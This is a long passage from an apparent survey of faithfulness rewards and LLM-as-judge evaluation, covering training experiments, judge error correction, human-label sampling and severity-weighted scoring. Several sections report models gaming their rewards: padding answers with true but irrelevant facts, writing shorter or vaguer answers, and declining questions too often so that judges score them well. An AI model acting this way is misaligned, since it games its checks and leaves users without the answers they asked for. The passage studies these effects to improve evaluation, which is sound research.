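In this experiment the model learned to write more true but less relevant statements, rather than to write less. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding the number of supported claims, an obvious way to discourage short answers, made this problem worse. Adding a relevance term, for which another language model compared each answer with a reference answer, solved it with almost no loss of accuracy.

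In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 if a judge found no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The share of false claims in the model's long answers fell by 39%, while the number of correct claims hardly changed. The model also learned to say when it didn't know, and gave 44% fewer wrong answers on one set of short questions and 22% fewer on another. Its score on AlpacaEval, a general test of helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when the reward was the share of supported claims. The researchers stopped training if a version lost more than 10% on any general test, so some of this stability was by design.

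A similar reward had much worse side effects in a 2026 experiment. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarded answers in which every sentence had support. They also had language models write a checklist for each question of the points that a good answer should cover. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Reward | Answers with full support | Checklist score | Factual sentences per answer |
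|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21% | 46% | 16.0 |
| Full support | 41% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Checklist | 10% | 55% | 36.0 |
| Full support, checklist and relevance | 27% | 50% | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the questions called for. The checklist score of a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 36% to 16%. In early runs its answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. Performance also fell on other tasks, including creative writing, where Qwen's win rate dropped from 21% to 11%.

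The two all-or-nothing experiments may have had different results because their scoring rules differed. The judge used by Chen, Asai and colleagues checked only for contradictions, so a detail that the web pages didn't mention wasn't penalized. Wang and colleagues also failed answers with unsupported sentences, which made every extra sentence riskier. The experiments also measured different things, since an answer can keep the same number of correct claims and still lose the ones the user needed.

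### Declining to answer

*KARL* (2026) explains how a model can come to decline too often under GRPO, which standardises the rewards within each group of attempts. Suppose a model gets a hard question wrong three times and declines once. A wrong answer earns −1 and declining earns r. For any r above −1, the advantage of declining is

(3/4)(r + 1) / ((√3/4)(r + 1)) = √3, or about 1.7

The size of the reward cancels out, so lowering r from 0.5 to −0.9 doesn't make training favour declining any less on this question. Once the model declines on every attempt, all the rewards are equal, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from the question.

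A faithfulness reward that counts an answer without claims as fully supported gives declining to answer the same score as a perfect answer. Training could then favour declining even on questions the model could answer from the source. In *KARL*'s experiments, rewarding only correct answers had the opposite effect, and the model stopped declining altogether and guessed.

### When the reward leaves faithfulness out

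These side effects are not a good reason to drop faithfulness from the reward. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical model trained only to reach correct conclusions. Its correctness rating rose by 0.60 points while its rating for factual support fell by 0.43, yet the overall score, which combined five ratings, still rose. Adding a faithfulness reward raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 and left correctness about the same. In *GRACE* (2026), which scores each step of a model's reasoning against a supplied text, a reward for task performance alone lowered the faithfulness of a small Qwen3 model from 67.7 to 63.6. Scores from a second judge, from a different company, fell by a similar amount. When a faithfulness reward was added, both judges' scores were higher than with training for task performance alone.

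### Checking that the answer meets the request

Jacovi and colleagues tested FACTS Grounding's eligibility check on 450 human-labeled responses, about a third of which didn't adequately address the request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the three judges, missed 63% of the inadequate responses, and GPT-4o missed 81%. (This assumes that "positive" in their results means inadequate, the only reading that fits how few answers the benchmark disqualifies.) The benchmark disqualifies an answer only if all three judges find it inadequate, so the combined check must miss at least 81%.

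Jacovi and colleagues chose the rule to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on grounding. Disqualifying those answers lowered the models' scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the top two models. The check would have missed most evasive answers, so the small effect doesn't show that they were rare.

Checklists like those of Wang and colleagues test for specific content, so they should catch more omissions. But each question needs its own checklist, and rewarding models only for satisfying the checklists halved the share of fully supported answers. The combined reward avoided this drop, but kept only 6 of the 20 points that the support reward had gained.

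### Separate judges for training and testing

Both 2025 experiments used different judges for training and testing, to avoid inflating the final score. Chen, Asai and colleagues, for example, used Qwen3-32B as the judge in training and GPT-4.1 models in testing.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how different such judges need to be. They pretrained five versions of a language model that differed only in their random starting point and data sample, then made five reward models from each. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them chose the best of several outputs, reward models that shared its pretraining rated that output higher than the others did. A test judge closely related to the training judge will therefore overstate the gain.

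Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarisers with an entailment reward that combined the scores of five reward models with different pretraining. The different pretraining did little to help. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, as they did with each reward model alone. A different judge can't solve this, because the shorter summaries do contain fewer unsupported claims. It can expose mistakes peculiar to the training judge, but omissions have to be measured separately.

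The test judge's scores also need to be checked against human ratings. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of the authors rated responses from 24 points in various training runs. Their scores differed from the test judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample is small and the raters were not independent, but the check covered outputs from models in training, which are the outputs that matter here.

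### Hidden tests and new judges

FACTS Grounding keeps 859 of its 1,719 tasks private, so developers can't train on them. A gap between a model's public and private scores could reveal tuning to the public tasks, but only if it were large, because scores already differed between the two halves in the first published results. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 77.5% on the public half and 70.9% on the private half, while GPT-4o did slightly better on the private half. Keeping tasks private also doesn't guard against habits such as brevity and copying, which raise the score on any document.

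Replacing the judges from time to time makes it harder to tune a model to one judge's mistakes. The second version of FACTS Grounding did this, and its developers compared old and new judges on 320 responses, of which people had found 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. The figures in *The FACTS Leaderboard* imply the following:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly failed | Resulting score |
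|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original prompt | 10 of 68 | 3 of 252 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 77% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 64% |

Based on the human labels, the score should have been 79%. The new judges detect far more ungrounded responses, but they also reject many good ones. Scores from the old and new judges are not comparable, so anyone who replaces a leaderboard's judge has to score the old models again. Tamber and colleagues also plan to replace FaithJudge's judge as better models appear.

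### Penalties for copying

A length limit, such as Vectara's, prevents a model from copying the whole article but not from building a short summary from copied sentences. A direct penalty for copying would push the model towards paraphrase. Among Ladhak and colleagues' control models, those that paraphrased more also made more real errors. Faithfulness judges also tend to flag correct paraphrases. It seems safer to report how much each system copies and to compare systems that copy equally often. This requires a set of control models, but it doesn't change what the systems learn.

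### Selection by leaderboard

A leaderboard can favour these habits even if no developer trains on its score. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model that are about equally good and releases the one with the best faithfulness score. If some versions happen to write shorter or vaguer answers, the company will tend to release one of those. Customers who choose products by their leaderboard rank add to the effect.

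A model's ranking can depend on how a score treats declined questions. Another part of the FACTS suite asks factual questions that models must answer from memory. GPT-5 mini declined 68% of them. It ranked 14th of 15 models by the share of all questions answered correctly, but seventh by the share of attempted questions answered correctly. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than GPT-5 on the first measure (57.0% to 55.7%) but lower on the second (58.2% to 64.3%), because GPT-5 declined more often. Vectara's hallucination rate, which excludes refusals, resembles the second measure. A buyer who looks at that rate without checking the answer rate published beside it will tend to pick models that decline more.

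### What carries over from translation

In both fields, tuning can improve a system while also inflating its score. Shy-hunyuan-MT was a very good translation system that its metrics overrated, and Roit and colleagues' summariser became twice as faithful while its classifier missed nearly all the remaining errors. In both fields, related judges also make some of the same mistakes.

Translation researchers could hope to fix most exploits with a more accurate metric, but even a perfect faithfulness judge would give high scores to outputs that copy the source or omit parts of it. Anyone who tunes a model to a faithfulness score therefore also has to measure coverage and relevance.

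The biggest gap in the evidence is human ratings. WMT has people rate both tuned and untuned translation systems every year, but in the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here, automatic judges measured the reported gains in faithfulness. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say they skipped human ratings because of the cost, which they put at about $4 per response. Rating 500 answers from a model before tuning and 500 after would then cost $4,000, which is little compared with the cost of training many models. Such ratings would show how much of the gain is real. They would also show whether current judges miss a larger share of a model's errors after developers tune the model to them, as the 2023 classifier did.

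## Error rates, base rates and human checks behind a decision

A translation agency that wants to publish some machine output unread needs to know how many bad segments it would publish and how much checking it would save. A metric's correlation with human ratings gives neither number. WMT's 2026 contest for finding error-free segments is built around this decision.

### Detecting error-free segments

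WMT26 (2026) does not let participants use reference translations, because a publisher would not have any. It counts ignoring an instruction that came with the text as an error. The organisers warn that the minimum human score of 85 for an error-free segment depends on the instructions to the raters, so nobody should apply it to scores from other sources without checking.

The contest ranks entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of error-free segments that a system passes, TN the flawed segments it holds back, FP the flawed segments it passes, and FN the error-free segments it holds back. Then

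MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

One baseline labels every segment as flawed. It prevents bad translations from being published but saves no work. Because TP and FP are both 0, the formula gives 0/0, which software normally reports as 0.

A system's pass/fail decisions depend on its cut-off as well as its scores. Garland and Berger compared two judges that separated good from bad translations about equally well over the full range of cut-offs. One had a slightly higher best MCC, but its MCC dropped quickly when the cut-off moved. They preferred judges whose MCC stayed high over a wide range of cut-offs, because the 2026 ratings came from a new method and the best cut-off on older data might be slightly wrong. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) avoided a numerical cut-off in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*. They prompted GPT-4.1 mini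 separately for fluency, accuracy and consistency, and passed a segment only if no reported error remained.

The organisers presented their findings in October 2026. The programme on the *WMT26* page lists their paper with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which refers to all the evaluation tasks, not just this one. A year earlier, Lavie and colleagues had found that metrics still had difficulty detecting errors accurately and balancing precision (the share of reported errors that are real) against recall (the share of real errors reported).

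### The same judge at two base rates

Suppose a faithfulness judge checks 10,000 answers. It flags 80% of unfaithful answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of faithful ones (its specificity). The table shows the results when 20% of the answers are unfaithful, and when a better model has reduced this base rate to 2%.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful answers flagged | 1,600 | 160 |
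| Unfaithful answers passed | 400 | 40 |
| Faithful answers flagged | 400 | 490 |
| Faithful answers passed | 7,600 | 9,310 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 25% |
| Rate the judge reports | 20% | 6.5% |
| MCC | 0.75 | 0.43 |

When the true rate is 2%, three in four flags are false alarms, and the judge's reported rate is more than three times the true one. When the true rate is 20%, the reported rate is exactly right, but only because 400 misses cancel 400 false alarms. A reported rate can therefore be accurate even when many of the verdicts are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue made 16 misses and 8 false alarms, but its reported rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

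This judge would underestimate rates of unfaithful output above 20% and overestimate those below it. Weak models would therefore look better than they are and strong models worse, which narrows the measured gap between them.

Even at a fixed base rate, the MCC doesn't determine which of two judges to use. Suppose a second judge, on the same 10,000 answers with 200 unfaithful ones, catches only 60 but wrongly flags only 36 faithful answers:

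| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged for a person to read | 650 | 96 |
| Unfaithful answers passed | 40 | 140 |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The first judge stops 100 more unfaithful answers than the second but requires 554 more readings. It is the better choice if stopping one unfaithful answer is worth more than about five and a half extra readings; otherwise, the second judge is better. The judges' equal correlations don't show which to choose, because they include neither these counts nor the value of stopping an unfaithful answer relative to the work of reading.

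### Correcting the reported rate

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two ways an answer can get a flag:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was meant for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

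true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the judge's measured rate is 6.5%, so the corrected rate is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015/0.75, or 2%.

The correction is unreliable when errors are rare. If the specificity is 94%, the same reported rate implies a true rate of 0.005/0.74, or 0.7%. If it is 96%, the true rate is 3.3%, and if it is 93%, the formula gives a negative number. A one-point mistake in the specificity changes the estimate by more than half because most of the flags are false alarms, which the formula subtracts.

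When a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both low, the denominator is small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable. With a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 70%, an error of one point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

These problems have occurred with real data. In the study of recommenders, one catalogue had only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found no defects in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When the reported rate is zero, the formula can only return zero or less.

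*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from peer reviews were similar. In a labelled set, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers set the corrected rate of similar pairs to zero whenever the judge labelled less than 3.2% of pairs similar, because 3.2% was its error rate on dissimilar pairs. But three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 1% to 9%. To include the uncertainty about the judge's error rates in the final interval, the researchers recalculated the correction 10,000 times with resampled data and error rates.

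### How many labels the correction needs

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for that interval. The uncertainty depends on how many answers the judge scores and on how many faithful and unfaithful answers people have labelled. Scoring more answers is easy, so the number of human labels soon limits how narrow the interval can be. In one of the paper's examples, it takes about 200 labels to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That might be enough to compare very different models, but it is useless for a rate around 2%.

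Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, with perhaps ten faithful and ten unfaithful answers, to find out where further labels would help most. For the judge in the example at a base rate of 2%, their formula gives about 27 faithful answers for every unfaithful one. The ratio is this high because almost all the uncertainty in the estimated number of unfaithful answers comes from the false-alarm rate, which is measured on faithful answers.

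Even with the best allocation, the correction would need more than 13,000 human labels to estimate the 2% rate to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, however many answers the judge scored. Labelling a random sample of answers and ignoring the judge would take about 3,000 labels for the same precision. At a base rate of 20%, however, the correction needs about a fifth fewer labels than a random sample. Lee and colleagues work out more generally when a corrected judge beats human labels alone.

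The correction also lets developers reuse the labels for another model, an advantage that these figures leave out. This requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same for both models, and the labels to include enough unfaithful answers to measure the sensitivity. Godbole and Jia had too few when they tried this. It is a strong assumption that the error rates stay the same. Kim and colleagues' judge, for example, may treat different kinds of good text differently. It ranked machine translations that people had post-edited first or second in every language pair, but ranked translations that people had written from scratch 13th on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that the post-edited text may be more polished, or that the judge penalises freer translation. In the second case, its specificity would depend on the style of the text. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad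 Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator that allows for such variation by treating groups of outputs separately.

### Combining judge verdicts with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't require the judge's sensitivity or specificity. People label a small random sample of the same system's answers, and the difference between their verdicts and the judge's is used to adjust the judge's rate on the full set. A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

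estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 6.5% of the 10,000 answers, and people label another 500 from the same system. They find 11 unfaithful answers (2.2%), while the judge flags 35 of the same 500 (7.0%). The judge's slightly higher rate on the 500 suggests that the sample contained slightly more unfaithful answers than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2.2 + (6.5 − 7.0) = 1.7%. With λ = 0, the judge's results don't affect the estimate, which is 2.2%.

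The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. Here it is about 0.23, which gives an estimate of 2.1%. Giving the judge full weight would make the variance of the estimate about 2.6 times what it is with the human labels alone, because at this base rate the judge's false alarms would add more noise than its correct flags remove. With the best λ, adding the judge never increases the variance.

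Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how much this can save. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, PPI can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − r²)

For yes-or-no verdicts, the correlation r is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). At a base rate of 20% it is 0.75, so using the judge can save up to 56% of the labels. At 2% it is 0.43 and the saving is at most 18%, which would reduce 3,000 labels to about 2,500. A correlation is useful for estimating this saving as long as it was measured on the same population. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares metrics on the same principle.

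PPI and the Rogan–Gladen correction fail in different circumstances. Suppose the 500 labels came from an older model with a 20% rate of unfaithful answers. The human labels and the judge would both give a rate of 20% on that sample, so PPI with λ = 1 would make no correction and give 6.5% for the new model. The Rogan–Gladen correction would use the same labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and would give the correct rate of 2%. Lee and colleagues favour it for this reason. But if the new model's errors are subtler and the judge's sensitivity has dropped, the old labels would bias the Rogan–Gladen correction too. PPI with fresh labels would remain unbiased, so fresh labels are the safer choice for a strong new model.

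### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the model they grade. If a judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are correct, then r² is at most 0.5. In that case, no unbiased method based on a random sample of labels can save more than half of them, however many answers the judge scores.

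At a 2% base rate, 200 of 10,000 answers are unfaithful. A judge that catches all 200 but also flags 200 faithful answers agrees with people 98% of the time, which is also the share of answers that are faithful. Half of its flags are wrong. People still have to label answers to find out that share, but in this example doing so takes 49% fewer labels than estimating the number of unfaithful answers directly.

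The judge in the running example agrees with people 94.7% of the time. When the model is faithful 80% of the time, the judge is more accurate than the model, and the theorem doesn't apply. If the model improves to 98%, the theorem applies, and the judge is right less often than a rule that passes everything. The theorem can therefore apply to a judge with a high agreement rate if the model is good enough.

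The main objection is that checking an answer may be much easier than writing one. Dorner and colleagues accept this and extend their result to judges that make fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes half as many can make a set of labels worth at most four times as many, and one that makes a tenth as many, at most twenty times. The false alarms that Godbole and Jia counted on GPT-4's answers suggest that faithfulness judges may not do so well on strong models, though this needs to be tested. If a model is faithful 99% of the time, a judge that makes half as many mistakes has to be right 99.5% of the time.

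In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. Dorner and colleagues also cite a 2018 study that applied essentially the same method to older text metrics such as BLEU and gained only about 10%.

A judge that agrees with people 95% of the time can still mislead someone choosing the better of two models, because it can overstate one model's error rate by five points and understate the other's by five. Without more information about the judge, only a gap of more than ten points guarantees the right choice, and leading models usually differ by much less.

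### Choosing which answers people read

The theorem assumes that people label a random sample. They can often learn more by using the judge's verdicts to decide what to read. Suppose reviewers read all 650 flagged answers and find 160 unfaithful ones. They also read a random 1,000 of the 9,350 answers that the judge passed, and find four more. Scaling up the second result gives an estimate of about 37 misses. The estimated true rate of unfaithful answers is then 2.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.6%. A simple random sample of 1,650 answers would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way.

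The judge's sensitivity is much less certain. The best estimate is 160 out of 197, or 81%, but the four errors in the sample are compatible with anywhere from about 10 to 96 misses overall, which would put sensitivity between 63% and 94%. This problem is common with strong models, because the misses are scattered among thousands of good answers and people have to read a great many of those to learn how often the judge fails. A developer who reports a precise sensitivity for a judge at a low base rate has probably measured it on a test set with more errors.

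Reviewers should also work without seeing the judge's verdict. In the study of recommenders, the labelling form showed the verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases the human labels towards it. That bias makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

When people have time to read only a fixed number of outputs, the judge has to rank the most suspicious first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) studies this problem in English translations of Pali texts. Language models labelled 3,000 items, and the researchers used 500 labels of their own as a check. They tested separately whether GEMBA scores predicted the researchers' labels and whether they predicted other models' verdicts. A triage score that predicts only another judge's verdicts sends people to the wrong outputs whenever both judges make the same mistakes.

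### Passing uncertain cases to people

A selective method accepts the judge's decision when its confidence is high and sends the other cases to people. The developer sets a maximum error rate among the answers that pass automatically, then uses human labels to find a cut-off that meets it. Suppose the limit is 1%, and people have labelled 2,000 answers that the judge has also scored from 0 to 1. The figures below are invented.

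| Pass answers that score at least | Answers passed | Unfaithful among them | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 1,200 | 4 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 1,500 | 10 | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The developer starts with the strictest cut-off and loosens it step by step until the upper limit exceeds 1%. That happens at 0.80, although the observed rate there is still below 1%, so the developer keeps the previous cut-off, 0.90. About 60% of answers then pass without review, and people read the other 40%. The order is fixed because the stated confidence would no longer be correct if the developer searched through hundreds of cut-offs for one that happened to look good.

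Conformal methods give a similar guarantee by comparing ranks. Suppose a developer has 99 answers that people found unfaithful, and sets the cut-off at the fifth-highest score the judge gave them. If a new unfaithful answer comes from the same source as those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It scores above the cut-off only if it takes one of the top five places, so its chance of passing is 5%. This holds however good the judge is and however its scores are distributed. If the judge is poor, though, the cut-off will be very high and people will have to read nearly every answer.

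The first procedure limits the share of passing answers that are unfaithful, while the rank argument limits the share of unfaithful answers that pass. Both limits are averages over all answers. A 5% limit on missed unfaithful answers could hold even if the miss rate were 1% for short factual answers and 30% for answers that combine figures from several tables. A developer who cares about one type of answer needs a separate set of labels for it.

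Selective methods can also distort comparisons between models. Dorner and colleagues discuss a 2024 proposal by Jung and colleagues in which judges abstain when their confidence is low. If a judge abstains more often on one model's difficult answers than on another's, scores computed from the remaining answers favour the first model.

### Why the bound fails on new or optimised data

The rank argument holds only if the new answer could just as well have been one of the labelled ones. A different model, a new type of document or a changed prompt can break this condition, and the guarantee includes no test for this. If the new unfaithful answers are more fluent than the old ones and the judge scores fluent text higher, more than 5% of them will pass.

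Optimisation breaks the condition in a predictable direction. Suppose the system now writes ten answers to each question and returns the one with the highest judge score. Take a question that the system misunderstands, so that all ten answers are unfaithful. If each has a 5% chance of scoring above the cut-off, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

The system returns that answer, and it passes. The judge and the cut-off are the same, but the miss rate on such questions rises from 5% to 40%. Real candidates resemble each other, so the increase would usually be smaller. Training against the judge can do more damage, because the model may learn to write unfaithful answers that score highly every time. Roit and colleagues' classifier, for example, missed a much larger share of unfaithful summaries after they used it as a reward.

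To restore the guarantee, people have to label answers from the final system, after all selection and training, and the developer has to set the cut-off again. It is better to base the new cut-off on a judge that played no part in the optimisation, because the same bound will usually require fewer human labels.

### Checking a sample of what passed

The most direct way to check a filter is to have people read a random sample of the answers it passed. This measures the quality of what users receive and doesn't require an estimate of the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

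If the sample contains no errors, a simple rule gives the upper limit. Suppose a share p of the passed answers is unfaithful. The chance that n random answers contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

By the rule of three, if people check 3,000 passed answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 0.1%. The limit is 1% after 300 answers with no errors, and 10% after 30.

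In the running example at a base rate of 2%, 40 of the 9,350 passed answers are unfaithful, or 0.43%. A sample of 300 passed answers would contain no unfaithful ones about 28% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 13 on average and almost never contain none.

Finding one error in 3,000 answers raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. With one error, the sample has to contain about 4,700 answers to support a limit of 0.1%. The developer should choose the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps reading answers until the limit looks low enough will claim more confidence than the data justify.

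The rule also assumes that readers catch every error, but human labels contain mistakes. If readers notice only 80% of unfaithful answers, 3,000 clean readings support a limit of 0.125%, and if they notice half, the limit is 0.2%. Developers can estimate the share that readers notice by mixing answers with known errors into the sample, though planted errors may be easier to spot than a strong model's own.

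## Which safety decisions faithfulness scores can support

The evidence needed to support a faithfulness score depends on how people use it. A judge that misses a fifth of errors may still show which of two models makes fewer, if it misses about the same share for each. The same judge is dangerous in a hospital that sends patients every summary the judge passes, if the missed errors include wrong doses. Developers use these scores to compare model versions, block or flag single answers, watch for drift, reward a model in training, and argue that a system is safe enough to release. In each case, it matters how serious the errors are and whether the score predicts what happens when someone relies on the output.

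### Serious errors and harmless ones

Suppose two versions of a clinical summariser each write 10,000 claims, and a perfect judge checks them all:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless slips | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong doses | 0 | 2 |
| Faithfulness score | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Total harm, if a wrong dose counts as 1,000 slips | 100 | 2,020 |

Version B has the better score but does twenty times as much harm. It would still score better under the severity weights used in translation metrics, whether a wrong dose counts as 5 slips (the usual MQM weight for a major error) or 25 (the GEMBA-MQM weight for a critical one). Version A scores better only if a wrong dose counts as more than 40 slips.

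MQM has a category for critical errors, which make a text unusable. But Agrawal and colleagues point out that many datasets don't mark them, because whether an error is critical depends so much on context. A metric trained on those datasets has little chance to learn that some errors are far worse than others.

Some newer evaluations rate harm separately. *HealMed* (2026), which tests language models on medical questions, has raters judge whether an answer's content is appropriate and then, on another scale, how much the answer could harm someone who relied on it. The harm scale runs from 5 (no foreseeable harm) to 1 (possible death or severe harm).

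A strict pass/fail rule can also reveal serious errors that an average score hides. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested three commercial models on the ancient Greek of the physician Galen and failed any translation with even one critical error. The pass rate was 87% for an expository text and 43% for a text about drugs. The expository text already had a published translation that the models may have seen in training, which could explain some of the gap. But the researchers suspect that rare technical terms cause many of the critical errors, and they suggest using word frequency to find risky passages before an expert reads them. A hospital could similarly have a person check every summary that mentions a dose, whatever its faithfulness score.

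Averages can also hide worse results for some groups of people. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professionals on hospital discharge instructions in Spanish and Portuguese, but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole.

### Scores and success on a later task

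People usually need a translation for some further task, so researchers have tested whether metrics predict success at that task. Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues (2022), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, gave machine-translated text to three English-language systems. One turned questions about flights into database queries, one found answers in a paragraph, and one tracked what a customer wanted during a conversation. The researchers kept only examples that a system had handled correctly in the original English, so that they could attribute a failure on the translated version to the translation.

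They then used nine metrics to predict which translations would fail, choosing each metric's cut-off on separate data. The table shows the Matthews correlation between prediction and outcome for four of the metrics.

| Metric | What it compares the translation with | Flight queries | Question answering | Customer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | reference | 0.234 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| COMET-DA | source and reference | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0.244 |
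| UniTE | source and reference | 0.225 | 0.012 | 0.262 |
| COMET-QE-DA | source | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.145 |

None of the nine metrics exceeded 0.262 on any task. In one Chinese request for a United Airlines flight, the translation left out the airline, which ruined the query, but COMET-DA gave it 0.51, far above the cut-off of −0.028. It gave −0.1 to a correct translation of another request. In the conversations, metrics often missed mistranslated names, such as "Lester" for "Leicester", and penalised translations for dropping pleasantries that the task didn't need.

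These results somewhat understate how well the metrics work. In a sample of the apparent mistakes on flight queries, a quarter were caused by the query system. It failed, for instance, when a translation said "direct" instead of "nonstop". The tasks also required exact answers, and the metrics are now old. Choosing a cut-off is a more lasting problem, because the best one varied widely between languages and tasks. For COMET-DA, the best cut-off averaged 0.21 for flight queries and 0.58 for conversations.

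Scores averaged over a whole model are more informative than scores for single outputs. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) compared models' translation scores with their results on other multilingual benchmarks, and the lowest median correlation for any benchmark was 0.62. The paper still recommends testing the task itself when the stakes are high. The contrast with Moghe and colleagues' findings resembles the gap between system-level and segment-level results at WMT.

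Even a model's average score can mislead when the task depends on one kind of error. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, had four models translate 360 short English texts about a single person into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers counted the people in each translation. EuroLLM 22B had the highest average quality score, 83.4, but readers counted exactly one person in only 78% of its translations. Gemma 3 12B averaged 82.5, and they counted one person in 88% of its translations. The error was usually a switch between "he" and "she" that made one person look like two. Mistakes about the number of people can have serious consequences. Mohammed and colleagues cite news reports of rejected asylum applications in which software had turned "I" into "we".

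They also had seven copies of a language model play a negotiation game in two languages, with a translation system between them. The system turned "disarmament" into "armament" in 46 messages. Games with more of these reversals had more failed moves (a correlation of 0.32), but their average quality scores were no lower. Games in which the system added harmless phrases such as "here is the translation" had much lower quality scores but did not have more failed moves. As with the two wrong doses, 46 errors among thousands of messages could hardly have changed an average, however well the metric detected them.

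### Comparing two versions of a model

A constant bias does little damage when a developer compares two versions. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of faithful claims from both, both look worse by about the same amount. An error is harmful when it affects the versions differently, for example because one paraphrases more or writes shorter answers. To rule this out, the developer needs human labels on both versions' answers to the same requests, from people who don't know which version wrote each answer. The developer also needs to measure coverage and serious errors separately.

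OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how one large developer makes this comparison. (A system card is a safety report that a company publishes with a model.) A language model with web access looked for errors in answers to prompts like those that ChatGPT users write, and classed them as minor or major. This is a test of factual accuracy against the web, which is not quite faithfulness to a supplied source, but the scoring works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the card, gives these results:

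| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, main version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The chart counts major errors separately and shows how much correct information each answer contains, while a single faithfulness score leaves out both. Both GPT-5 models made fewer errors than their predecessors but also gave fewer correct claims. The main GPT-5 model gave 13% fewer than GPT-4o, so some of its improvement may come from saying less.

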